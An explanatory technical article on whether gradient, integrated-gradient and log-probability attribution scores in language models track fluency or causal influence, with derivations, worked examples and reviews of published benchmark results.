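# Do gradient and log-probability attributions in language models measure fluency or causal influence?

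## What do attribution, fluency and causal influence mean?

In the study of language models, attribution means scoring how much a piece of text contributed to a model's output. The piece may be a word in the question, a sentence in the model's reasoning before it answers, or an example from its training data. People use these scores to choose training data, and for debugging and auditing. *RIFT* (2026), which proposes a new way to score prompt tokens, gives the example of a system that looks up facts before it answers, where one wants to know which of those facts the answer actually used.

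Many of these scores come from the model's own probabilities, which also reflect how expected the wording is. A sentence can be expected and still contribute nothing to the model's output.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the prefix "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again.

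The network's last layer actually produces raw scores called logits, one per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits have no absolute scale, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token can become more probable because its own logit rose or because another token's fell.

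The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. These products quickly become tiny, so people add log-probabilities instead. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. rOpenSci's *Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability*, the guide to a piece of open-source software, scores a proverb with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The table below gives the natural log-probabilities from that example, and its other two columns are calculated from them.

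| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | none (nothing precedes it) | | |
| apple | −10.9 | 0.00002 | 15.7 |
| doesn | −5.50 | 0.004 | 7.9 |
| 't | −0.0008 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| fall | −3.60 | 0.027 | 5.2 |
| far | −2.91 | 0.054 | 4.2 |
| from | −0.745 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| the | −0.207 | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| tree | −0.281 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| . | −1.30 | 0.27 | 1.9 |

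The total is about −25.4, or −2.8 per token. "apple" accounts for over 40% of it because almost any noun can follow "The". The fragment "'t" adds almost nothing to the total because hardly anything else follows "doesn", even though the sentence's meaning depends on the negation it carries.

Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", it is 1.21 in natural-log units, and it would be 1.39 if all four were equally likely. Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is and, unlike surprisal, doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

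Low surprisal is roughly what people mean when they call a text natural. Human readers are sensitive to something similar. In rOpenSci's *Worked-out example*, reading times for Chinese sentences rose by about 0.7% for each extra bit of surprisal. But low surprisal can have several sources. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of France is", which a good model completes with "Paris" rather than "Tokyo". The model may have learned a fact, or, as the paper acknowledges, it may only have learned that "Paris" ends such statements more often.

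Fluency is narrower than log-probability in general. It means how probable a piece of text is from its local wording alone, whatever its part in the argument. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, get at this by scoring each step of a model's reasoning while hiding the earlier steps from the model, and in a stricter version hiding the question too. For a single step $s$ of $L$ tokens, the stricter version amounts to

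$$\text{fluency}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}).$$

A step can do well on this measure and still be false, irrelevant or in the wrong place.

### An idle sentence and a decisive one

Take a small problem: notebooks cost 4 dollars each and every third one is free, so what do 7 notebooks cost? Suppose a model writes:

> Let us work through this step by step. Third and sixth free, so paid: 5. 5 × 4 = 20. The answer is 20.

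The opening sentence is a stock phrase with no effect on the answer, which depends on the clipped, awkward sentence that follows. Suppose someone replaces one of these sentences and has the model regenerate everything after it. The figures here are made up.

| Sentence | Mean log-probability per token | Replacement | Chance of answering 20, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let us work through this step by step." | −0.3 | "Here is the working." | 0.90, 0.90 |
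| "Third and sixth free, so paid: 5." | −2.5 | the same, with 6 in place of 5 | 0.90, 0.05 |

A score that rises with log-probability wrongly ranks the idle sentence above the decisive one. A score that rises with surprisal ranks them correctly, but only because the decisive sentence happens to be less probable. It would rank a garbled aside about the weather just as high. Fluency can therefore confound a score in either direction, and a correct ranking on one example doesn't rule this out.

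### How the scores work

Each token enters the network as a vector of numbers, its embedding $x_i$. A gradient method computes the derivative of an output quantity $f$, typically the logit or probability of the token the model produced, with respect to each embedding. The token's score is the length of that derivative, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$, which measures sensitivity, or how fast the output would change if the embedding moved slightly. Gradient times input instead uses the dot product $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, which can be positive or negative. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models, notes that plain gradients can be unstable and can saturate.

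*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with a simple function. Let $f(x)$ equal $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stay at 1 for larger $x$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input matters, but the slope at $x = 2$ is zero and so is the gradient score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes the same criticism of first-order scores in generative language models.

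Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed as the remedy, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The method's weakness is that it needs a baseline. A black image can reasonably represent "no input" in vision, but text has no obvious equivalent, and Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

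A perturbation attribution scores a token by how much the model's output drops when the token is deleted or masked with a placeholder. Computing it requires no derivatives, but it takes at least one extra run of the model per token.

Attribution to training examples uses the derivative with respect to the model's weights. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two standard methods. TracIn takes the dot product of the loss gradients on a training example and a test example, then sums these products over saved checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, so that long answers don't dominate because of the size of their gradients, and keeps the top 5% of examples for fine-tuning.

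Other scores, such as the one in *RIFT*, are built from attention weights, the numbers that determine how much one token's representation draws on another's.

These methods need not agree. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) got different word rankings from plain gradients, a smoothed variant and integrated gradients for the same model and the same prediction, "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". They also give an example that makes it harder to dismiss fluency as noise. After "At the polling station people", a model predicts "vote". The verb is plural because of "people", and it is "vote" rather than "sing" because of "polling station". Both are real reasons for the prediction, one grammatical and one about meaning, but a single score per word doesn't separate them. Ferrando and colleagues describe a partial fix, which is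 to explain why the model favors one candidate token over another. Comparing "vote" with "votes" would bring out the influence of grammar, and comparing it with "sing" would bring out the influence of the topic.

### Influence means intervention

Causal influence is the change in the model's behaviour when someone alters one part and either lets the rest respond or holds it fixed. In notation borrowed from causal inference, $f(x \mid \text{do}(c = \tilde{h}))$ is the output when researchers set component $c$ of the computation to the value $\tilde{h}$, and the influence of $c$ is the difference between that output and the ordinary one. The intervention can also be a simple edit to the text. For example, if an attribution method gives "France" a high score for the answer "Paris", Bau Lab recommends changing "France" to "Italy" and checking that the answer becomes "Rome".

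The definition leaves some choices open, such as whether to keep the later steps fixed when we change an earlier one. If we change 5 to 6 in the notebook solution and let the model continue, it will probably write 6 × 4 = 24. If we make the same change but keep the line "5 × 4 = 20", the answer will probably stay 20, because the model can copy it from that line. Both experiments measure causal influence, but of different kinds, so we have to specify which kind we mean when we make a claim about a reasoning step's influence.

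Checking which sentences appear more often in correct solutions doesn't show which ones help produce right answers. Suppose "Let us work through this step by step" opens 80% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. That could happen purely because the model tends to use the phrase on easy questions, which it also tends to get right. In that case, adding the phrase to a solution to a hard question wouldn't make a right answer more likely.

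This objection doesn't apply to gradients, since they do describe the effect of a change. But the change is infinitesimal and the altered vector corresponds to no word, so the effect may differ a good deal from that of replacing "France" with "Italy". Integrated gradients covers a larger change but still offers no general guarantee. Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof that it and SHAP, a popular perturbation method, can in realistic settings be unreliable at predicting how a model would behave on altered inputs. People still use gradients largely because they take less computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that interventions require a separate run of the model for each component, whereas one backward pass scores all components together.

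### Three meanings of "attribution tracks fluency"

The phrase can express three different claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

It may mean that the score depends on the probability of the output being explained. Suppose 20 and 24 are the only possible answers, and the decisive sentence adds 2 to the logit of 20. If the two answers were equally likely without the sentence, it raises the probability of 20 from 0.50 to 0.88. If the logit of 20 was already 4 higher, it raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.998. The sentence's score is about 25 times smaller in the second case when measured in probability, but the same in both cases when measured in logits. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the sentence did change the probability less, but it makes scores hard to compare across outputs or methods. For example, in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain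 Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), the gradient scores explain a raw logit and the erasure scores explain a probability, so some of any difference between them could come from the scale.

A more damaging claim is that the score depends on how common or predictable the scored text itself is. For example, we could reword the decisive sentence as "The third and sixth notebooks are free, so we pay for 5." This says the same thing in far more ordinary wording, so the sentence's mean log-probability might rise from −2.5 to −0.8. If the model still answers "20" nine times in ten, and still changes its answer to match when someone changes the 5 to a 6, then the sentence's influence has not changed, and a score that differs a lot between the two versions is responding to the wording.

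The remaining claim concerns perturbation methods, which can turn fluent text into odd text by deleting words. Removing "by" from the idle sentence leaves "Let us work through this step step," with no information about the notebooks lost. Yet if the odd phrasing alone lowers the probability of answering 20 from 0.90 to 0.84, the method credits "by" with a contribution of 0.06. Sundararajan and his co-authors raised this concern about images in 2017. When scrambling the important pixels lowers the output, they noted, the reason may only be that the network never saw such an image in training.

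## Why does the gradient of a log-probability depend on how likely the token is?

Gradient attribution differentiates an output quantity, commonly the log-probability of the token the model generated. The resulting score depends partly on that token's probability. This dependence follows from the softmax formula, so it holds for any language model and any text.

### The derivation

Let $y$ be the token the model wrote, with logit $z_y$ and probability $p_y$. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

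$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to the thing we want to score, such as the embedding of one input token. The second term becomes an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

That average still includes $y$ itself. Combining its term, $p_y \nabla z_y$, with the first one leaves $(1-p_y)\nabla z_y$ minus the terms for the other tokens. The other tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so the same factor comes out of the whole expression:

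$$\nabla \log p_y = (1-p_y)\Big[\nabla z_y - \sum_{v \neq y} q_v \nabla z_v\Big], \qquad q_v = \frac{p_v}{1-p_y}$$

The weights $q_v$ are the other tokens' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The bracketed term, or contrast, compares the input's effect on the logit of $y$ with its average effect on the other tokens' logits. In the notebook problem, if 20 and 24 are the only possible answers, the contrast for 20 is the gradient of $z_{20} - z_{24}$.

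The factor $(1-p_y)$ is close to 0 when the token is very likely and close to 1 when it is very unlikely. This makes sense because a log-probability can't rise above 0. A token with probability 0.99 has a log-probability of about −0.01, so no edit to the input can raise it by more than about 0.01.

### Which comparisons the factor distorts

For a single output token, the factor is the same for every input. Suppose two words in a question have contrasts of length 3 and 1. They score 1.5 and 0.5 if the answer has probability 0.5, and 0.03 and 0.01 if it has probability 0.99. The ranking and the ratio stay the same, so someone who only wants to know which words mattered most for one predicted token can ignore the factor.

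The dependence on probability becomes a problem when we compare or add scores across output tokens. Suppose three output tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, and their contrasts are equally long. The table shows each token's share of the total gradient length for three choices of output quantity.

| Probability of the token | Log-probability | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 3.7% | 33% |
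| 0.5 | 33% | 93% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 3.7% | 33% |

With the log-probability, the least likely token counts 99 times as much as the most likely one, although by assumption the input affects all three contrasts equally. The token at 0.99 would need a contrast 50 times as long to count as much as the token at 0.5. That can happen, since a model is sometimes certain because of one strong clue. So the factor strongly favors surprising tokens, but it doesn't determine the final ranking.

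The gradient of a sentence's log-probability is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, so the factor 1 − p affects how much each token contributes. Suppose a model answers "The total comes to 20", giving "comes" a probability of 0.1 (it could as easily have written "is") and "20" a probability of 0.98. The factor is 0.9 for "comes" and 0.02 for "20", a ratio of 45 to 1. Unless the contrast for "20" is larger by a similar ratio, the resulting scores mostly explain the choice of verb.

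Derivatives with respect to the model's weights contain the same factor, so it also affects attribution to training examples. TracIn takes dot products of gradients, and an example with many surprising tokens tends to contribute a longer gradient. LESS uses cosine similarity, which removes the overall length of each example's gradient, but surprising tokens within the example still affect its direction more than predictable ones do.

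Mean log-probability has the opposite bias. The three tokens in the table have log-probabilities of −0.01, −0.69 and −4.6, so a score that rewards high log-probability ranks the 0.99 token first, while a score based on gradient length tends to rank it last. A confidence score and a gradient score can therefore rank a sentence differently only because of how predictable it is.

### Probability, logit or a difference of logits

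The gradient of the probability is $p_y$ times the gradient of the log-probability, so its factor is $p_y(1-p_y)$. This factor is largest when $p_y = 0.5$ and small when $p_y$ is near 0 or 1, which explains the 93% in the table. For a single output token, this factor again does not change the ranking.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried gradients of the log-probability in Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients at an inner layer of an image classifier into a heatmap. In their illustration, the result was barely distinguishable from the heatmap for the probability. This may be because, for one image and one class, the two gradients differ only by the constant factor $1/p_y$, which disappears when the heatmap is rescaled for display. Lerma and Lucas did see a difference with a method that adds up gradients along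 a path of altered images, where $p_y$ changes from step to step.

The gradient of the logit, $\nabla z_y$, has no such factor, but it can be large even when the input has no effect on the prediction. An input can raise every logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas point out that the probability's gradient is then zero, while the logit's gradient can be any size. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding to every logit a term that depends on one position in the network's last pooling layer. The logit-based heatmaps were badly distorted, while the probabilities and the heatmaps based on them stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas altered the classifier deliberately, so their result shows that the problem is possible but is little evidence of how large it is in an ordinary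 language model.

A difference of two logits, $z_y - z_w$, avoids both problems, because any rise they share cancels and the gradient has no factor of $(1-p_y)$. However, the result depends on which alternative $w$ one chooses, as with "vote" against "votes" or "sing" in Ding and Koehn's example.

The log-probability implicitly contrasts $y$ with every alternative, averaging the differences weighted by how likely each alternative is. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM heatmaps. If most of the probability not assigned to "vote" after "At the polling station people" went to other plural verbs, such as "wait" and "queue", the contrast for "vote" would mostly reflect the topic, because the alternatives also fit the grammar.

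Differentiating the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, keeps this average and removes the factor, because the gradient is then exactly the contrast (last column of the table). All output tokens then start out with the same weight, even a comma and the answer, which isn't always desirable.

In practice, whether logits or probabilities work better seems to depend on the attribution method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) observes that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between explaining the two. In its tests, the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities and path-integration methods with logits, while the better choice for plain gradient methods varied. Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is confident.

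### Saturation and what integrated gradients repairs

Those vanishing gradients are another example of saturation, and the softmax is one cause of it. In the notebook problem, suppose that 20 and 24 are the only possible answers, and that the log-odds of 20 rise steadily from −2 to 6 as we fade in the embeddings of the decisive sentence from blank ($\alpha = 0$) to full strength ($\alpha = 1$).

| $\alpha$ | Log-odds of 20 | Probability of 20 | Slope of probability | Slope of log-probability |
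|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The sentence raises the probability of the token "20" by 0.88, but the slope at the real input is only 0.02, so gradient times input gives the sentence a score of 0.02. The slope is small because the sentence has already raised the probability so far that making it slightly stronger or weaker would barely change the result.

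Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along the whole path and recovers the full 0.88. Differentiating the log-odds would also work here, because their slope is 8 throughout, but this only removes saturation in the final softmax. Attention weights also come from a softmax and can saturate inside the network, and choosing a different output quantity doesn't fix that.

Integrated gradients scores still depend on the output token's probability, because they sum to the change in the output. Suppose the blank baseline gives each of the three tokens from the earlier example a probability of 0.001. Their log-probabilities then rise by 6.9, 6.2 and 2.3, so they receive about 45%, 40% and 15% of the total credit. The most predictable token now gets the most credit, whereas plain gradients of the same log-probabilities favor surprising tokens.

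The attributions have a fixed sum, but how it is divided among the inputs depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, using a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it receives all the credit. A method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input half. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They justify the straight line by symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

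A path also passes through places where gradients are misleading, such as the flat stretch near the real input in image models. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path for an image classifier into an unsaturated and a saturated part, and found that the full attribution resembled the saturated part more. Although the output hardly changes in the saturated part, individual pixels can still receive large positive and negative contributions there, because these only have to cancel in total. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) therefore argues for concentrating on the stretch where the output rises.

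Language models seem to have more trouble at the blank end of the path. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a LLaMA-3.2 model predicts that someone is "liberal", apparently because the text mentions Columbia. When the embeddings were scaled down to about 1%, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, early positions that draw a lot of attention whatever they contain. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The gradients from these two parts of the path dominated the sum and obscured "Columbia". It is a single example, but it shows why repairing saturation can create a new error. No real text corresponds to embeddings scaled to 1%, and a model's sensitivity there may have little to do with how it processes the actual sentence.

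### Embedding length and word frequency

Gradient times input can also depend on probability through the input token. The score is the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If two tokens have the same gradient length and angle, but one has an embedding twice as long, that token gets twice the score. If common words had longer embeddings, they would get larger scores because they are common.

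The evidence doesn't support a single rule for how embedding length changes with token frequency. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured embedding lengths in four open models and estimated token frequencies from 540 MB of public text, because the real training data is secret. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for those that appear about once every 6,000 tokens, then dips to 1.05 for the most frequent. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, but its median length peaks at 0.96 at a much lower frequency and then falls to 0.79. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the median length rises throughout, though only from 1.57 to 1.75.

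Part of the variation may come from whether a model ties its weights, meaning that it uses one matrix both to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) compares tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B early in training. In the untied version, the lengths of the input embeddings had barely changed from their starting values, whatever the token's frequency. In the tied version, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined.

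Older results also conflict. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work in which frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. For BERT, *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites one study that found a correlation between length and frequency and another that found a negative one. The BERT vectors come from inside the network, after it has mixed in the context, so they are only indirect evidence about input embeddings.

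Normalization can also affect gradient scores. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) explains that GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, and its first attention layer divides the sum by the sum's standard deviation. If the network used only the divided vector and there were no position vector, doubling an embedding would leave the output unchanged and halve the gradient. Plain gradient scores would therefore depend on embedding length, while gradient times input would not. GPT-2 also passes the undivided vector to later layers, so embedding length could affect both scores to some degree.

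The effect looks modest. The medians in Qwen3.8-27B differ by about 40% between the rarest tokens and the peak, compared with the 99-fold difference that $(1-p_y)$ produced between output tokens. Frequency is also a rough proxy for fluency. The fragment "'t" is almost certain after "doesn" and very unlikely after "apple", but its embedding is the same in both places.

### How Jacobian Scopes chooses

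Liu and colleagues make the choice of output quantity explicit. They take the model's final hidden state $h$, the vector from which it computes the logits, and offer three options for a direction $v$ in that space. An input token's score is the length of the gradient of $v \cdot h$ with respect to that token's embedding, with $v$ held constant.

Semantic Scope uses the direction that produces the target token's logit, so it computes the plain gradient of that logit. It is recommended for questions about meaning and bias, such as the one in the "liberal" example.

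Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $h$ most alters the whole predicted distribution. The paper recommends it where several next words would be acceptable, as in translation. The method finds this direction from the curvature of the KL divergence, the usual measure of change between two distributions. This curvature can be computed from the logits. The gradient of the KL divergence can't be used because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero. With only two possible tokens, the Fisher direction reduces to the difference between their logits, up to a scale factor.

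Temperature Scope uses the direction of $h$ itself, so it scores how much an input changes the length of $h$. A longer $h$ pointing the same way gives a more peaked distribution. The method is recommended for numerical series, where the model spreads its prediction over neighboring numbers and no single number is the right target.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 story passages in which predicting the last word requires the wider context and 1,000 German–English translation passages. They replaced the 5%, 10% or 20% highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the correct token's log-probability fell. The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did best on translation with Gemma-3 4B.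 The margins were often small. On the stories with LLaMA-3.2 1B, Fisher Scope scored 1.32, gradient times input 1.28 and random choice 0.26.

Fisher and Temperature Scopes did this well without using the correct token, even though the test measures that token's log-probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely predictions depend most on the words that move the whole distribution. The results also bear on embedding length. Semantic Scope and their version of gradient times input use the same logit gradient and differ only in whether they multiply it by the embedding. Each did better in six of the 12 combinations, so the multiplication brought no consistent gain or loss.

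This test can't detect the distortion from $(1-p_y)$ because it only ranks input tokens for one output token at a time. Fisher Scope drops a similar factor. In the two-token case, the full measure of distributional change includes $p(1-p)$, which Liu and colleagues can leave out because it is the same for every input token. Anyone who adds Fisher scores over a long answer has to decide whether to restore this factor. Restoring it gives more weight to positions where the model was uncertain; otherwise, a near-certain token can count as much as one the model could easily have written differently.

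## Where have attribution methods been found to follow something other than influence?

Researchers have repeatedly found attribution methods giving high scores to text that has little influence on the model's output, or low scores to text that has a lot. Few of these results show that the scores follow probability. Some show that scores depend on another surface feature, such as a word's position, and others show only that a method failed to identify a known cause. The experiments on input text rarely measured the scored text's probability, so an effect of fluency could have gone unnoticed in many of them.

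### Saliency for next-word prediction

Ding and Koehn (2021) tested three methods of saliency, an older name for attribution to input words, on a Transformer and two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a QRNN). To separate grammatical from topical reasons for a prediction, they replaced each model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. After "the consultant that loves the parents", a singular prediction should depend on "consultant", so a method passes if it scores that word above "parents". When the model wrongly predicts a plural, the method passes if it scores "parents" higher.

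On newspaper sentences with the Transformer, gradient times input passed 55% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Integrated gradients passed 73% of the time, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, passed 84%. On constructed sentences with the LSTM, gradient times input passed only 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

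A result that far below chance suggests the scores were following something, though probably not the noun's distance from the verb. Gradient times input passed 37% of the cases where the LSTM predicted the verb's number correctly and 21% of those where it didn't. It tended to favor whichever noun disagreed with the prediction, which a fixed preference for nearer or more common nouns wouldn't easily produce. A method that always chose the noun nearest the verb would have passed 14% and 86%.

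Ding and Koehn also swapped nouns while keeping the grammar the same. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should give similar patterns of scores. For the Transformer, the patterns had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.55 with gradient times input and 0.60 to 0.78 with SmoothGrad. For the QRNN, the correlation with SmoothGrad fell as low as 0.17.

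The test shows that scores depend on the choice of word, but not why. Fluency could be involved, since "nun" is much rarer than "woman", but Ding and Koehn didn't relate the changes in score to word frequency or probability. The model may also treat "nun" as stronger or weaker evidence for "she", in which case the scores should differ.

The benchmark also assumes that the model uses the grammatical subject to choose the verb's form. In one sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago", a Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that wasn't the subject. Either the methods were wrong, or the model used the wrong noun to reach the right answer. Finding out would require an intervention, such as making that noun plural.

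### Contrastive explanations

When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", gradient times input gives most of the credit to "from". This is reasonable because "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" also meet that requirement. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) therefore uses the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the predicted word and a chosen alternative, which largely cancels the influence of "from". The credit goes to "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and to "stop" when it is "walking".

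They tested this on 12 grammatical patterns from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For each pattern, they wrote a rule to identify the input word that determines which sentence is grammatical, then recorded that word's attribution rank among the input words. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2, which is 1 if that word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

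| Example (predicted word last) | Mean distance to deciding word | Random scores | Gradient × input | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help herself | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| This person shouldn't criticize this upset child | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The second and third patterns both depend on "this", which requires a singular noun. Gradient times input is almost perfect when "this" comes immediately before the noun, but worse than random when an adjective separates them. So its near-perfect result came largely from a tendency to favor the last word of the input. That tendency depends on a surface feature, position, rather than on probability. It also varies by model. GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 0.42 and 0.36 on the same two patterns.

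Contrast doesn't always help. It roughly halved the gradient score for "this mouse", and it also worsened the results for that example when Yin and Neubig blanked out words one at a time. Contrast tended to help more when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

They also asked ten machine-learning graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Using a contrastive version of the method that blanks out words raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are small for a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

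Contrastive attribution cancels what the two candidate outputs have in common, but the wording of the input can still affect the score. If we replaced "dog" with "hound" and the model's preference for "barking" over "crying" stayed the same, the contrastive score for the animal word could still change, because the new word has a different embedding and a different probability. Yin and Neubig didn't test such rewordings.

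### A hidden cause in a long text

Grammar only suggests which word a model should use. A stricter test is to insert the information the model needs for its answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up fact, that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", inside a long passage about other things. They then asked the model for the password, checked that it answered correctly, and applied several attribution methods to the answer.

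They measured the share of the total score that fell on the system instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. Everything else is filler, so ideally the share would be 100%. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. AT2 learns to attribute from attention weights. ABO (attention bias optimization) is the method Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Share at 1,000 tokens | Share at 10,000 tokens |
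|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient length | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the drop at longer lengths as a collapse in accuracy, and most of the score does go to filler. But some drop is unavoidable when ten times as much text shares a fixed total, so it is fairer to compare each method with equal scores. By that standard, AT2 improves as the text gets longer, from 2.8 to 7.8 times the equal-score share, and gradient length stays about the same, at 1.4 and 1.6 times. With LLaMA-2-7B at 4,000 tokens, however, gradient times input did slightly worse than equal scores, 1.7% against 1.9%.

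The scores are badly misleading if read as percentages of influence, but they may still identify the most important passages reasonably well. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring 90% of tokens from long question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B then answered 41% of the questions correctly when they chose the tokens by gradient length, 56% with AT2, 65% with ABO and only 4% with uninformative scores. Gradient length is crude, but it clearly carried information about which text the model needed.

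In a heatmap of AT2 scores, much of the misplaced weight on the filler was concentrated on punctuation and common function words, such as "the" and "of". This is the closest the experiment comes to evidence about fluency, since these tokens are usually easy to predict. However, they also tend to attract attention for other reasons. AT2 is built from attention weights, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues blame the structure of attention. They didn't compare predictable function words with surprising ones, so the heatmap shows that scores depend on the type of token, but not whether probability plays a role.

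The test also assumes that the filler has no influence. This seems nearly true for the content of the answer, but the filler could still change how confident the model is, and the paper doesn't report the effect of removing it.

ABO gives each input token an adjustable number that raises or lowers the attention paid to it throughout the network. It then searches for the setting that makes the answer most probable, with a penalty that keeps most of the numbers small. The idea came from a prompt with three contradictory passwords, where the model answered with the first. Adding attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14% to 40% and changed the model's answer. Because ABO intervenes on the model's attention, it comes closer to measuring causal influence than a gradient at a single point does. But it finds the tokens that could make the answer more probable if the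 model attended to them more, which may not be the tokens that produced the answer.

### Reasoning between the question and the answer

Modern models often write long reasoning before they answer, which gives attribution methods much more text to assign credit to. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several facts scattered through a long text, once with reasoning and once without. It answered correctly both times. They traced the answer back with AttnLRP, a method that starts from the output and divides its score among the inputs of each layer in turn. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of the total score assigned to it rose from about 80% to over 90%.

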